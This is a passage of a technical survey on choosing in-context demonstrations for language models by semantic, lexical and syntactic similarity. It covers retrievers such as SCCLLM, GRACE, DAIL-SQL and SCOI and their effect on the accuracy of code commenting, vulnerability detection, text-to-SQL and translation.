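# Choosing in-context demonstrations by semantic, lexical and syntactic similarity, and what the choice does to the reliability of language model predictions

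## In-context learning and the choice of demonstrations

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to do a task by following examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. Fine-tuning, the older way to fit a model to a task, adjusts the parameters, typically on thousands of labelled examples. In-context learning needs only a prompt with a few solved cases, called demonstrations, followed by a new, unsolved case, called the query. Here is such a prompt for a small task on program code.

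```
Is the function faulty? Answer yes or no.

def mean(xs): return sum(xs) / len(xs)
Faulty: yes

def last(xs): return xs[-1] if xs else None
Faulty: no

def first(xs): return xs[0]
Faulty:
```

The model continues the text, and the right continuation is "yes", because `first` fails on an empty list just as `mean` does. The instruction doesn't mention empty lists, so the demonstrations have to show that they matter, and that the answer should be one word. The demonstrations could also mislead the model, because `first` is much closer in wording and purpose to `last`, which is labelled "no", than to `mean`. A model that copied the label of the closest-looking demonstration would miss the fault.

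### From pool to answer

A developer can use the same demonstrations for every query or have a program pick new ones each time. *What Makes Good In-context Demonstrations for Code Intelligence Tasks with LLMs?* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) calls a fixed set task-level and a set picked per query instance-level. Picking per query requires a large stock of labelled examples, whereas a fixed set requires only a handful.

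1. A pool supplies the candidates. Usually it is the training set of the task: for writing comments on Java functions, Gao and colleagues had 164,923 functions with their comments. Where no such set exists, developers borrow solved examples from a related task or let a language model write the answers, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in their survey *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*.
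2. A retriever scores the items in the pool against the query.
3. The retriever keeps *k* items. The simplest rule takes the *k* highest scores, which can fill the prompt with near copies of one another. Some systems instead sort the pool into clusters and take the best item from each, or choose one item at a time and let each choice depend on those before it.
4. A rule puts the *k* items in order, for instance with the most similar one last, next to the query.
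5. A template joins demonstrations and query into one prompt. Code is long, so space can run short. Codex, the OpenAI code model in most of Gao and colleagues' experiments, accepted 8,001 tokens (words, word fragments or symbols). With four demonstrations they allowed each one about 1,600.
6. The language model generates an answer $\hat{y}$ from the distribution $p(\hat{y} \mid d_1, \ldots, d_k, x)$, where the $d_i$ are the demonstrations and $x$ is the query.

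Luo and colleagues define the retriever's goal as finding the set of demonstrations that makes the correct answer most probable. But the correct answer is unknown at retrieval time, and testing candidates on the language model takes a separate run for each one. Most retrievers therefore use the similarity between candidate and query, which takes little computation. Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, object that such a score ignores the knowledge the language model already has. Most experiments in this field examine whether similarity is a good enough proxy for usefulness.

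### Semantic, lexical and syntactic similarity

Two pieces of code can be alike in what they do, in the words they use, or in their grammatical structure. Each kind of similarity can occur without the others.

| Similarity | What it compares | A pair that is close in this respect only |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | meaning, or what the code does | `total = sum(prices)` and `for p in basket: acc += p` |
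| Lexical | words and other tokens | `while not ready: wait(lock)` and `lock = not wait(ready)` |
| Syntactic | grammatical structure | `area = width * height` and `debt = loans - savings` |

Research on code similarity outside in-context learning makes much the same division, but papers draw the boundaries differently. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) classifies CrystalBLEU, a measure that counts shared runs of tokens, as token-based, while *TIDE* (2026) classifies it as semantic.

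The simplest lexical measure is the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct tokens two texts share divided by the number of distinct tokens that occur in either. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) use it in *Automatic Smart Contract Comment Generation via Large Language Models and In-Context Learning*, where ChatGPT writes comments for programs that run on a blockchain. The two texts in the table's lexical pair share four of their five distinct words, so their index is 0.8, ignoring punctuation.

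Jaccard treats every token alike, which is a weakness, since `return` turns up almost everywhere and tells a retriever very little. BM25 corrects for this by weighting each shared word by its rarity. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) calls it the dominant lexical ranking function in modern search. In the version that Lù (2024) sets out in *BM25S*, the score of a pool item $d$ for a query with tokens $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ is

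$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_i \ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_i+0.5}{n_i+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_i}{f_i+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of items in the pool, $n_i$ the number that contain token $q_i$, $f_i$ the count of that token in $d$, $|d|$ the length of $d$ and $L$ the average length. The logarithm is the rarity weight. In a pool of 1,000 functions, a token that occurs in 900 of them has a weight of about 0.11, and one that occurs in five has a weight of about 5.2. The fraction on the right increases each time the token is repeated, but by a smaller amount each time. The constant $k_1$, usually between 1.2 and 2, sets how quickly these increases shrink, and $b$, usually 0.75, sets the penalty for long texts. At $k_1 = 1.2$ and average length, ten occurrences count almost twice as much as one.

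Lù compared five variants of BM25 at the same settings on a standard collection of text-search tasks and found that their average scores ranged from 39.5 to 39.9 points. Preparing the text by stripping word endings made more difference, adding over a point. The corresponding decision for code is whether to split names such as `getUserName` into their parts, since the unsplit name will never match `user`.

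Semantic similarity needs an encoder, a neural network that turns a text or program into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The retriever then compares two embeddings $u$ and $v$, most often by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Nearest-neighbour selection takes the *k* pool items whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Some retrievers use straight-line distance instead of the cosine, as Zhao and colleagues do with vectors from CodeBERT, an encoder trained on code and ordinary language. Embeddings can capture synonyms and related topics that BM25 misses, and they take little computation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings* that comparing 10,000 programs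 pair by pair with a language model would take about 50 million runs, whereas an encoder needs 10,000.

To measure syntactic similarity, Zhao and colleagues parse each program into an abstract syntax tree, which records how its statements and expressions fit together. They flatten each tree into a sequence and count the smallest number of edits, $\mathit{lev}$, that turns one sequence into the other. For sequences of lengths $a$ and $b$, the similarity is $(a+b-\mathit{lev})/(a+b)$. Their retriever uses semantic similarity to make a shortlist, then a weighted sum of lexical and syntactic similarity to make the final selection.

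None of these numbers measures what a program does when it runs. *CSSG* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two programs that both set `x = 1` and `y = x + 1`, after which one sets `z = x + 1` and the other `z = y + 1`. Their trees have the same shape, so a measure that ignores variable names rates them identical, yet `z` ends up as 2 in one and 3 in the other. Lu and colleagues also tested how well various measures distinguish a pair of correct solutions from a correct solution paired with a wrong one, using competition programs in C++, Python and Java. The gap between the two groups was small for all of these measures, averaging 0.04 standard deviations for Jaccard, 0.12 for edit distance between trees, and 0.16 for their own measure, which follows how values and conditions flow through the program.

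Embeddings have the same problem, although they are called "semantic". Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo rewrite programs to look similar but function differently, and ran tests to confirm the change. BGE-M3, a general-purpose text encoder, rated nearly all of the rewritten programs as equivalent to the originals. Training on examples of the same kind raised its score from 0.0025 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect. Similarity between off-the-shelf embeddings is therefore weak evidence that two programs behave alike.

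### What counts as reliable

Accuracy, the share of queries that a model answers correctly, is the usual yardstick, and for fault-finding it can flatter. If five functions in a hundred are faulty, a model that always answers "no" is 95% accurate and useless. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real faults that the model finds. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

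$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low unless both are high. Li and colleagues report an example in which CodeBERT, without further training, classified pairs of programs by whether they do the same thing, using a cosine similarity of 0.5 as the cut-off. Its recall was 0.980 but its precision was 0.132, giving an F1 of 0.233. A classifier that answered "same" for every pair would get roughly that score.

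Reliability also includes stability and calibration. If a model's answer about a function changes when demonstrations are swapped or reordered, the answer is weak evidence about the function. Gao and colleagues measured sensitivity to order by running each selection method with three different orders and dividing the standard deviation of the scores by their mean. A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often they are right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% probability should be correct. A retriever could raise accuracy but worsen calibration if it made the model more confident in its remaining errors, so a gain on one measure does not guarantee a gain on the others.

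### From random examples to nearest neighbours

Few-shot prompting became prominent with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They compared zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction, with one-shot prompts and few-shot prompts, which typically had 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted into 2,048 tokens. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 answered 14.6% correctly with no demonstrations and 29.9% with a few-shot prompt. Brown and colleagues drew the demonstrations at random. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) showed that accuracy varied widely with the demonstrations drawn. On a test of sentiment in film reviews, five random draws gave accuracies from 86.9% to 95.8%. Liu and colleagues instead used nearest-neighbour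 selection, in which a sentence encoder finds the training examples closest to each query. With 64 demonstrations, this raised GPT-3's accuracy on Natural Questions from 28.6% with random examples to 41.6%.

GPT-3 did more than repeat its neighbours' answers. When Liu and colleagues left out the language model and used the answer of the single nearest example, they got 24.0% on Natural Questions. On a second set of film reviews, a vote among neighbours scored 50.2%, about chance, while GPT-3 with the same encoder's neighbours reached 92.0%. However, some of the gain on factual questions seems to come from facts in the examples. When GPT-3 was asked which garden served as the model for the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, its prompt included a paraphrase of the question with an answer that named the Persian style. A label marking one function as faulty does not carry over as readily to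 another function, which is a reason for caution in applying these results to code.

The results also depended on the encoder, because its training determines which examples count as nearest. On TriviaQA, another question set, GPT-3 scored 57.5% with neighbours chosen by RoBERTa, a general language encoder, and 59.2% with random examples. After RoBERTa was trained on sentence matching, its neighbours brought GPT-3 to 62.4%. But that training slightly lowered accuracy on the film reviews, where an encoder trained on sentiment did best.

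The pattern mostly holds for more recent models, but the size of the gain varies widely. Kweon and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model from 2024, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and nearest neighbours raised accuracy from 46.4% with random examples to 66.3%. On science questions, where the model already scored 92.0%, nearest neighbours added less than a percentage point. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B on common-sense questions, random examples did slightly better, 56.6% to 56.3%. Results are even less consistent outside language. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) reports that retrieving similar examples beats random choice in image tasks but not in robot control, where the outcome depends on a whole sequence of movements. Developers continue to use demonstrations. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends three to five examples that mirror the actual use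 case but vary enough that the model does not pick up unintended patterns.

Since Liu and colleagues, researchers have studied the choice of demonstrations with several designs, which answer different questions. Theory and the analysis of trained retrievers can explain why a similar demonstration should help, and under which assumptions. Comparisons of selection methods keep the model and the task fixed and change the retriever, so they can show that a score rises but seldom why. Paired benchmarks, which match each faulty program with its nearly identical repaired version, show whether a model distinguishes the two or relies on surface resemblance. Altering the demonstrations, for example by giving them wrong labels or renaming their variables, shows which parts of them the model uses. Varying their order and number shows how much a prediction depends on their arrangement. Measurements of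 confidence can show whether a model that a demonstration has misled at least assigns its answer a lower probability.

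## How the three kinds of similarity are combined

The best-documented combination of the three similarities began with CCGIR, a system that Guang Yang and colleagues published in 2022 to supply comments for smart contracts without a language model. It searches a stock of commented functions for the one most similar to the new function, then reuses that function's comment word for word. Copying works fairly well because contract developers reuse much of each other's code. In 2023 Zhao and colleagues, some of whom had worked on CCGIR, turned its search into a retriever for in-context learning. Their system, SCCLLM, puts the five best matches and their comments into a prompt for GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's main ChatGPT model at the time. *GRACE* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kind of retrieval to finding vulnerabilities, which are faults an attacker can exploit.

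A retriever that works well for comments could work badly for vulnerabilities, even with the same formulas. A comment describes what a function is for, and functions that look alike mostly serve the same purpose. But whether a function is vulnerable can depend on a single character.

### The shortlist

SCCLLM's pool holds 23,776 functions from the site Etherscan, written in Solidity, a language for smart contracts. The functions average about 80 tokens, and their comments about 12. The retriever first splits names at their capital letters, so that `getBalance` becomes `get balance`, then passes up to 256 tokens of each function to CodeBERT to get an embedding of 768 numbers. In the code in jun-jie-zhao's GitHub repository *SCCLLM*, these numbers are an average over CodeBERT's first and last layers.

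The retriever then whitens the embeddings, which means that it rescales them so that no direction dominates the comparison. Let $\mu$ be the mean of all embeddings in the pool and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how the 768 numbers vary together. Every covariance matrix can be written as $\Sigma = U\Lambda U^{\top}$, where the columns of $U$ are directions at right angles to one another and the diagonal of $\Lambda$ holds the variance along each. Whitening keeps the 256 directions with the largest variance and divides by the standard deviation along each:

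$$\tilde a=(a-\mu)\,U_{256}\,\Lambda_{256}^{-1/2}$$

The semantic comparison of functions $A$ and $B$ is the squared straight-line distance between the whitened embeddings:

$$D(A,B)=\sum_{i=1}^{256}\left(\tilde a_i-\tilde b_i\right)^2$$

Zhao and colleagues label this quantity "semantic similarity", but it is a distance, so small values mean that two functions are close.

In effect, $D$ divides each squared difference by the variance along its direction. Suppose the pool has a variance of 4 along one direction and 0.25 along another. A gap of 2 along the first and 0.5 along the second then each add 1 to the distance. Without whitening, they would add 4 and 0.25, and the ranking would mostly follow the first direction, whether or not that direction was related to meaning. Because $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ come from the pool, a developer who switches to another pool has to recompute them.

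The ten functions with the smallest distance form the shortlist, and the second stage chooses only from these. If the most useful demonstration ranks eleventh by distance, it is excluded, however high its lexical and syntactic scores. The shortlist is only about 0.04% of the pool. The encoder also cuts off each function after 256 tokens, so anything later in the function has no effect on the distance. This seldom matters for short Solidity functions but could matter a good deal for long C functions.

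Zhao and colleagues put the semantic stage first because earlier work had found that semantic similarity retrieves better matches than lexical or syntactic similarity. This order also saves computation. Computing the edit distance between two 100-element sequences takes about 10,000 steps, so comparing a query with the whole pool would take over 200 million steps, while comparing it with ten functions takes about 100,000.

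### The second ranking

For the functions on the shortlist, the retriever computes the two other scores described earlier. The lexical score, $\mathrm{lex}$, is the Jaccard index. The syntactic score, $\mathrm{syn}$, is $(a+b-\mathit{lev})/(a+b)$ for two flattened syntax trees of lengths $a$ and $b$.

A weighted sum decides the final order, and the top five functions go into the prompt:

$$\mathrm{score}(A,B)=\lambda\,\mathrm{lex}(A,B)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{syn}(A,B),\qquad \lambda=0.7$$

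Semantic distance determines which functions are shortlisted but is not part of this sum, so the closest function gets no advantage over the tenth-closest for being semantically closer.

The real balance between those two is also more lopsided than 0.7 to 0.3. If inserting, deleting or replacing an element each counts as one edit, a sequence of length $n$ can always become any other sequence of length $n$ in at most $n$ edits, by replacing every element. Its syntactic score is then $(2n-n)/2n=0.5$. Two trees of equal length with nothing in common thus score 0.5, and a score of 0.6, which sounds like a moderate resemblance, is close to none. For lengths $a \le b$ the minimum is $a/(a+b)$. Among candidates as long as the query, syntax can therefore shift the total by at most 0.15, whereas the Jaccard index can shift it by 0.70. (Some software counts a replacement as two edits, a deletion plus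 an insertion, and in that case the minimum falls to 0.)

Because the scores are added, a high value on one can also make up for a low value on the other. At $\lambda=0.7$, a Jaccard index that is 0.1 higher offsets a syntactic score that is 0.23 lower.

### A worked example

Suppose the task is to say whether a piece of C code is faulty, and the query is this line:

```
if (len >= i) buf[i] = c;
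```

The array `buf` has `len` places, numbered from 0 to `len - 1`. The line is faulty because the check allows a write when `i` equals `len`, which is one place past the end of the array. The shortlist contains two candidates, and in candidate B the array `out` has `max` places.

```
A (safe):    if (len > i) buf[i] = c;
B (faulty):  while (max >= k) { out[k] = v; k++; }
```

The query has 12 distinct tokens, counting punctuation. Candidate A shares 11 of them and has one of its own, `>`, so its Jaccard index is 11/13, or 0.85. If the tree sequence records a comparison but not its operator, A's syntactic score is 1.0. Candidate B has 15 distinct tokens and shares seven with the query, all operators and punctuation, so its Jaccard index is 7/20, or 0.35. B's syntactic score is assumed to be 0.76.

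| Candidate | Label | Lexical | Syntactic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 1.00 = 0.89 |
| B | faulty | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.76 = 0.47 |

Candidate A wins easily, although it has the opposite label and B has the same fault as the query. A is ahead on both scores, so it would win at any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and even a perfect syntactic score would raise B only to 0.55. This is the right result for a retriever used in comment writing, since one comment ("store a character if it fits") would suit both A and the query. Tests on near-identical code would be needed to show whether the closest item misleads a model in practice. The contrast might even help a model that compares the two lines carefully.

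The smart contract data contain real pairs of this kind. Zhao and colleagues print two functions from their original data, one requiring a block number to equal a certain value and the other requiring it to differ from that value. Their Jaccard index is almost 0.9, and both have the same comment, which says that the user isn't already feeding a horse. The team removed as many such pairs as it could by hand, because using the same comment for opposite functions makes poor data. In the printed examples, placeholders also replace numbers, strings and truth values, so the retriever may be unable to distinguish a function that returns true from one that returns false.

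### What SCCLLM achieved

The SCCLLM prompt starts with an instruction to write a one-sentence summary, followed by the five retrieved functions with their comments, and then the new function. It also includes an instruction to make the new comment no longer than the top match's comment, and quotes that comment, which therefore appears in the prompt twice.

Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 2,972 functions. Their main measure was BLEU, which scores a generated comment from 0 to 100 by how many runs of up to four words it shares with the developer's comment. SCCLLM scored 33.41 and CCGIR 31.21. CodeT5, a pre-trained code model fine-tuned for the task, scored 30.93, and Rencos, which combines retrieval with a trained network, scored 30.92. The differences between SCCLLM and the others were statistically significant.

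SCCLLM uses CCGIR's retriever, so the modest gap of 2.2 points is roughly the gain from giving a language model five neighbours instead of copying the comment of one. The difference nearly disappears on ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words (17.42 to 17.33). It is wider on ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that two comments share, even if other words come between them (27.89 to 24.05).

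Copying the retrieved comments was therefore enough to get most of the score, but GPT-3.5-turbo needed several of them to benefit. It scored 22.43 BLEU with no demonstrations, 18.42 with one, 29.05 with three and 33.41 with five. With one demonstration, it was also far below CCGIR, which copies a retrieved comment. Zhao and colleagues suspect that comment length explains the drop with one demonstration, because the prompt without demonstrations set a fixed limit of 15 words and shorter comments tend to score better. If they are right, BLEU here partly measures whether the model has learned the terse style of contract developers.

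People also judged the comments, which avoids that problem. Five researchers and developers with at least three years' experience of smart contracts rated the output of all four systems on 340 functions, without knowing which system had produced each comment. On a scale from 1 to 5, SCCLLM averaged 3.31 for similarity to the original comment, 3.80 for naturalness and 3.92 for informativeness, higher than the other systems on all three.

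Zhao and colleagues removed the retriever's parts one at a time and reran GPT-3.5-turbo on 340 functions from the test set to see which parts matter.

| Selection of the five demonstrations | BLEU | Change | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 31.73 | | 26.79 |
| Without whitening | 28.54 | −10% | 23.85 |
| Without the lexical and syntactic stage | 27.99 | −12% | 23.23 |
| Random | 19.04 | −40% | 13.49 |

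Random choice causes by far the largest drop, so retrieving similar functions clearly helps for this task and this model. Whitening affects the prompt only by changing which candidates are shortlisted, because the second stage ignores semantic distance. The 3.2 points lost without whitening must therefore come from good candidates that failed to reach the top ten, which suggests that the shortlisting step limits performance. But the test removed both the rescaling and the reduction from 768 to 256 dimensions, so either could be responsible.

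Lexical and syntactic similarity were also removed together, so how much each contributes is unknown. Syntax may well contribute little, given its narrow range in the sum. Both versions pick five functions from the same ten, so the second stage can replace at most five demonstrations. It also changes their order and determines which comment the prompt quotes as the limit on length. Any of these effects could account for part of the 3.7 points.

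The table also does not support ranking whitening against the second stage, because their results are only half a point apart. The full method's own scores on the sample (31.73) and the whole test set (33.41) differ by more than that. Zhao and colleagues chose the sample size using a formula for estimating a percentage to within five points, which does not directly apply to differences in BLEU.

They also read 50 poor comments to find out what went wrong. In some, GPT-3.5-turbo had explained the code correctly but in different words from the developer's, so the low score reflects a limitation of BLEU more than a bad comment. Others strung together words from the code, such as "cap" and "period", without explaining that the function checks whether a purchase is possible. In a third group, the model had reused the comment from a demonstration whose code was almost the same as the query's. The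 example they print still described the query's code correctly, so copying only lowered its score. Copying a label could do more harm, because two nearly identical functions can have different labels.

### From comments to vulnerabilities

That risk applies to GRACE, because its demonstrations include a verdict on whether the code is vulnerable. Its retriever closely resembles SCCLLM's but uses CodeT5 instead of CodeBERT as the encoder. Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues explain in *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) that GRACE uses CodeT5 to find candidates close in meaning, then re-ranks them by shared tokens and syntax-tree similarity. GRACE keeps only one example. In the bounds check above, that example would be candidate A, so the only verdict in the prompt would be "safe".

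GRACE adds a description of the query's structure to SCCLLM's design, based on a code property graph. This graph combines a program's syntax tree, the order in which its statements can run, and how those statements depend on one another. According to *CGP-Tuning* (2025), which proposes another way to give a model such graphs, GRACE writes the graph out in ordinary language and adds it to the prompt. For the bounds check, this text could show that the write to `buf` depends on the comparison before it, which points to the right line, but whether the comparison is `>=` or `>` is still one small detail in a long description.

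The description also adds computation, because a language model relates every token of its prompt to every other, so the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. *CGP-Tuning* gives the computation for GRACE's prompt as proportional to $(N+|V|+|E|)^2$, where $N$ is the length of the code, $|V|$ the number of nodes in the graph and $|E|$ the number of connections between them. For a function of 200 tokens with 150 nodes and 250 connections, the total length is 600 instead of 200, which takes nine times as much computation.

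Lu, Ju and colleagues evaluated GRACE on Devign, Reveal and Big-Vul, three collections of functions labelled as vulnerable or not. A survey, *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), lists its scores with GPT-4 as 0.651 on Devign, 0.431 on Reveal and 0.355 on Big-Vul. These are apparently F1 scores, which depend on how common vulnerable functions are in each set. A program that flags every function has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share $p$ of vulnerable functions, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. About 45% of the functions in Devign are vulnerable, so flagging all of them yields about 0.62, not far below GRACE's score. Vulnerable functions are much rarer in the other two sets, so GRACE's lower scores there are a greater achievement.

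Big-Vul also has many wrong labels and duplicate functions, according to earlier work cited by Kaniewski and colleagues. Duplicates favour any method based on retrieval, because the pool may contain a copy of the query with the right answer. GRACE adds both the example and the graph to a plain prompt, and totals like these do not show how much each contributes to a gain. They are therefore weak evidence that combined similarity helps to find vulnerabilities.

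*SVA-ICL* (Gao, Chen and Zhang, 2025) asks DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight Chinese model from 2024, to rate the severity of known vulnerabilities in code. Its retriever shortlists candidates by whitened CodeBERT embeddings and scores words and syntax much as SCCLLM does. It then uses a separate text encoder to compare the vulnerabilities' written descriptions. Code similarity counts for 70% of the final score and description similarity for 30%. The prompt holds four demonstrations, with the most similar one last.

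On a data set of 12,071 vulnerabilities in C and C++, SVA-ICL beat the best earlier methods by at least 7.7 percentage points in accuracy and 5.3 in F1. Adding descriptions makes sense, since two vulnerabilities can have similar consequences in very different code. But the retriever compares descriptions only after it has used code embeddings to select candidates, so it excludes a past vulnerability with a nearly identical description if its code embedding is too far away.

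CCGIR, SCCLLM, GRACE and SVA-ICL share an author, Xiang Chen of Nantong University. The favourable results for this combination therefore come largely from one group of connected researchers, who chose the settings and ran the comparisons, so independent comparisons are stronger evidence.

### Matching the question and the answer

Other fields combine the similarities by different rules. In text-to-SQL, for example, a model turns a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-SQL Empowered by Large Language Models*, argue that demonstrations should resemble the new case in both the question and the SQL that answers it, because the model has to learn how one maps onto the other. The right SQL is unknown when the demonstrations are retrieved, so their method, DAIL-SQL, uses a draft of it instead.

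1. It masks the names of tables and columns and any specific values in the questions. "How many authors are there?" and "How many farms are there?" then become the same question.
2. It embeds the masked questions and ranks the pool by distance from the new one.
3. A preliminary model writes a draft SQL statement for the new question.
4. DAIL-SQL compares the draft with the SQL of each pool item and skips items whose similarity is below a threshold.
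5. The highest-ranked items that remain become the demonstrations.

A threshold excludes any item whose SQL has the wrong structure, however similar its question is. In SCCLLM's weighted sum, a high lexical score could compensate for that mismatch.

Gao, Wang and colleagues tested five ways of choosing demonstrations on the 1,034 development questions of Spider, a standard benchmark. In Spider, the demonstrations always come from different databases from the query's. The table gives the results for GPT-4 with five demonstrations. Exact match is the share of answers whose SQL has the same components as the reference answer. Execution accuracy is the share of answers that return the right result when run.

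| Basis of selection | Similarity of SQL to the correct answer | Exact match | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.48 | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Question | 0.61 | 58.2% | 79.9% |
| Masked question | 0.77 | 66.8% | 82.0% |
| Masked question and draft SQL | 0.94 | 71.9% | 82.4% |
| Masked question and correct SQL | 0.97 | 74.4% | 84.4% |

Replacing random choice with DAIL-SQL's rule (fourth row) raises exact match by 20 points but execution accuracy by only 3. Different SQL statements can return the same result, so most of the improvement is in how the answer is written, not whether it is right. SCCLLM's BLEU scores may also reflect wording more than correctness, since BLEU rewards closeness to a reference text. DAIL-SQL's rule improved correctness more for text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, whose execution accuracy rose from 72.1% to 80.5%.

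Masking the question improved execution accuracy more than using the draft SQL did. For GPT-4, choosing demonstrations by the unmasked question was barely better than choosing at random. Masking added 2.1 points, or about 22 questions, and the draft added another 0.4 points, or about four questions. Selecting with the correct SQL instead of the draft, which is possible only in an experiment, added two more points, so errors in the draft evidently reduced the gain.

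Masking would also change the scores in the bounds check example. If every variable becomes `v`, the Jaccard index with the query is 8/10 for candidate A and 8/13, or 0.62, for candidate B. The lead of A, the safe candidate, shrinks from 0.50 to 0.18, but A stays ahead because `while`, the braces and the `++` still lower B's score. Using a draft answer for retrieval is harder to transfer to fault detection. A SQL statement has a structure that a retriever can compare, but a fault detection answer is a single word that much of the pool shares.

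### Covering the query with a set

All of these rules score each candidate separately, so the five winners may be five versions of the same thing. In machine translation, Tang, Wang and Wu (2024), in *SCOI*, instead choose demonstrations that cover the new sentence as a set. Lexical coverage is the share of the sentence's words $W_x$ that occur anywhere in the chosen demonstrations $Z$:

$$\mathrm{WordSetCov}(x,Z)=\frac{|W_x\cap W_Z|}{|W_x|}$$

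Unlike the Jaccard index, this measure carries no penalty for extra words in the demonstrations.

Syntactic coverage uses dependency trees, which link each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. SCOI rewrites the tree as a polynomial. Each type of grammatical link has its own variable. A word with no dependants becomes the variable $x_l$ of its link, and a word with dependants $n_1,\ldots,n_k$ becomes

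$$P=x_l\left(1+\sum_{i=1}^{k}P(n_i)\right)$$

In "dogs chase cats", the verb is the root $r$, with a subject $s$ and an object $o$, so the sentence's polynomial is $r(1+s+o)=r+rs+ro$. Each term represents the path from the root to one word. SCOI computes the difference $d$ between the exponents of two terms and sets their similarity to $1/(1+d)$. For each term of the new sentence, it finds the highest similarity to any term in the demonstrations, then averages these values to get the syntactic coverage.

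Suppose the only demonstration is "birds sing", which is $r+rs$. The terms $r$ and $rs$ have exact matches, so each scores 1. The closest match for $ro$ is $r$, which lacks one variable, so $ro$ scores 1/2. Coverage is $(1+1+0.5)/3$, or 0.83. Adding a second demonstration with an object would raise coverage to 1, while adding another sentence like "birds sing" would leave it unchanged.

SCOI alternates between syntactic and lexical coverage, so it doesn't have to weigh one against the other. It picks the first demonstration for syntactic coverage, the second for lexical coverage given the first, and so on up to four. It chooses from 100 candidates retrieved by BM25, ten times as many as SCCLLM shortlists, and does not use embeddings.

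In the bounds-check example, candidate A covers every token of the query except `>=`. Once A is in the prompt, the set-based rule's next pick for lexical coverage must therefore contain `>=`, as candidate B does. SCCLLM's formula counts the same token as only one difference in 13. However, the set-based rule ignores labels, so a safe line containing `>=` would satisfy it equally well. Tang and colleagues did not test the rule on code.

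The gains in translation were small but consistent on average. Tang and colleagues used XGLM-7.5B, a multilingual Meta model from around 2021, to translate between English and German, French or Russian in both directions. They scored the output with COMET, a trained measure of translation quality. Averaged over the six directions, random demonstrations scored 54.45, BM25 55.22 and SCOI 56.11. A BM25 variant that also tries to cover runs of words scored 55.89, so syntax accounts for only part of SCOI's margin over plain BM25. The methods ranked in the same order with Alpaca, a model of similar size that Stanford researchers built in 2023.

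Tang and colleagues tested each component of their method separately, which the SCCLLM experiments did not do for theirs. Lexical coverage alone and syntactic coverage alone each had a lower average score than alternating between the two. They also ranked the 100 candidates individually by syntactic similarity, without considering the set as a whole. This averaged 55.52, slightly above BM25, but produced worse translations than BM25 in three of the six directions. Adding syntactic similarity does not always improve results, and how a retriever combines it with the other kinds of similarity can matter as much as whether it is included.

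The benefit also varied with the quality of the parser, the program that builds the trees. SCOI did worst with French, where the parser was weak, and better with Russian, where the parser was strong. Parser quality is less of a problem for code, because a programming language has an exact grammar and a parser can build the tree of a valid program without guesswork. Parsing the German data took an hour, compared with nine minutes for computing coverage and 90 minutes for running the language model.

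None of the rules so far is learned from the language model that will use the demonstrations. People set the weight of 0.7, DAIL-SQL's threshold and SCOI's alternation by trial or judgement. CTQ Scorer, the only trained method in Tang and colleagues' comparison, fits a model for each language pair to weigh features such as embedding similarity and length. It averaged 56.60 with XGLM, half a point above SCOI.

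## Why similar demonstrations should help: theory and the analysis of trained retrievers

Researchers have proposed three main explanations of how a language model uses its demonstrations, and these imply different choices for a retriever. If the model takes a vote among the demonstrations' answers, weighted by similarity to the query, similar demonstrations help as long as they usually share the query's answer. If it uses the demonstrations to identify the task, they have to rule out other tasks, and their similarity to the query matters less. If it copies whatever followed a similar passage earlier in the prompt, the most similar demonstration matters most, even when its answer is wrong. A large model may well do all three at once.

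### A weighted vote

Kernel regression is a statistical method that predicts the answer for a new case by averaging the answers of known cases, with more weight on the similar ones:

$$\hat y=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} K(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} K(x,x_i)}$$

Here $x$ is the query, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input and answer of demonstration $i$, and the kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are. For a yes-or-no task, "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, so $\hat y$ is the share of the vote that goes to "yes".

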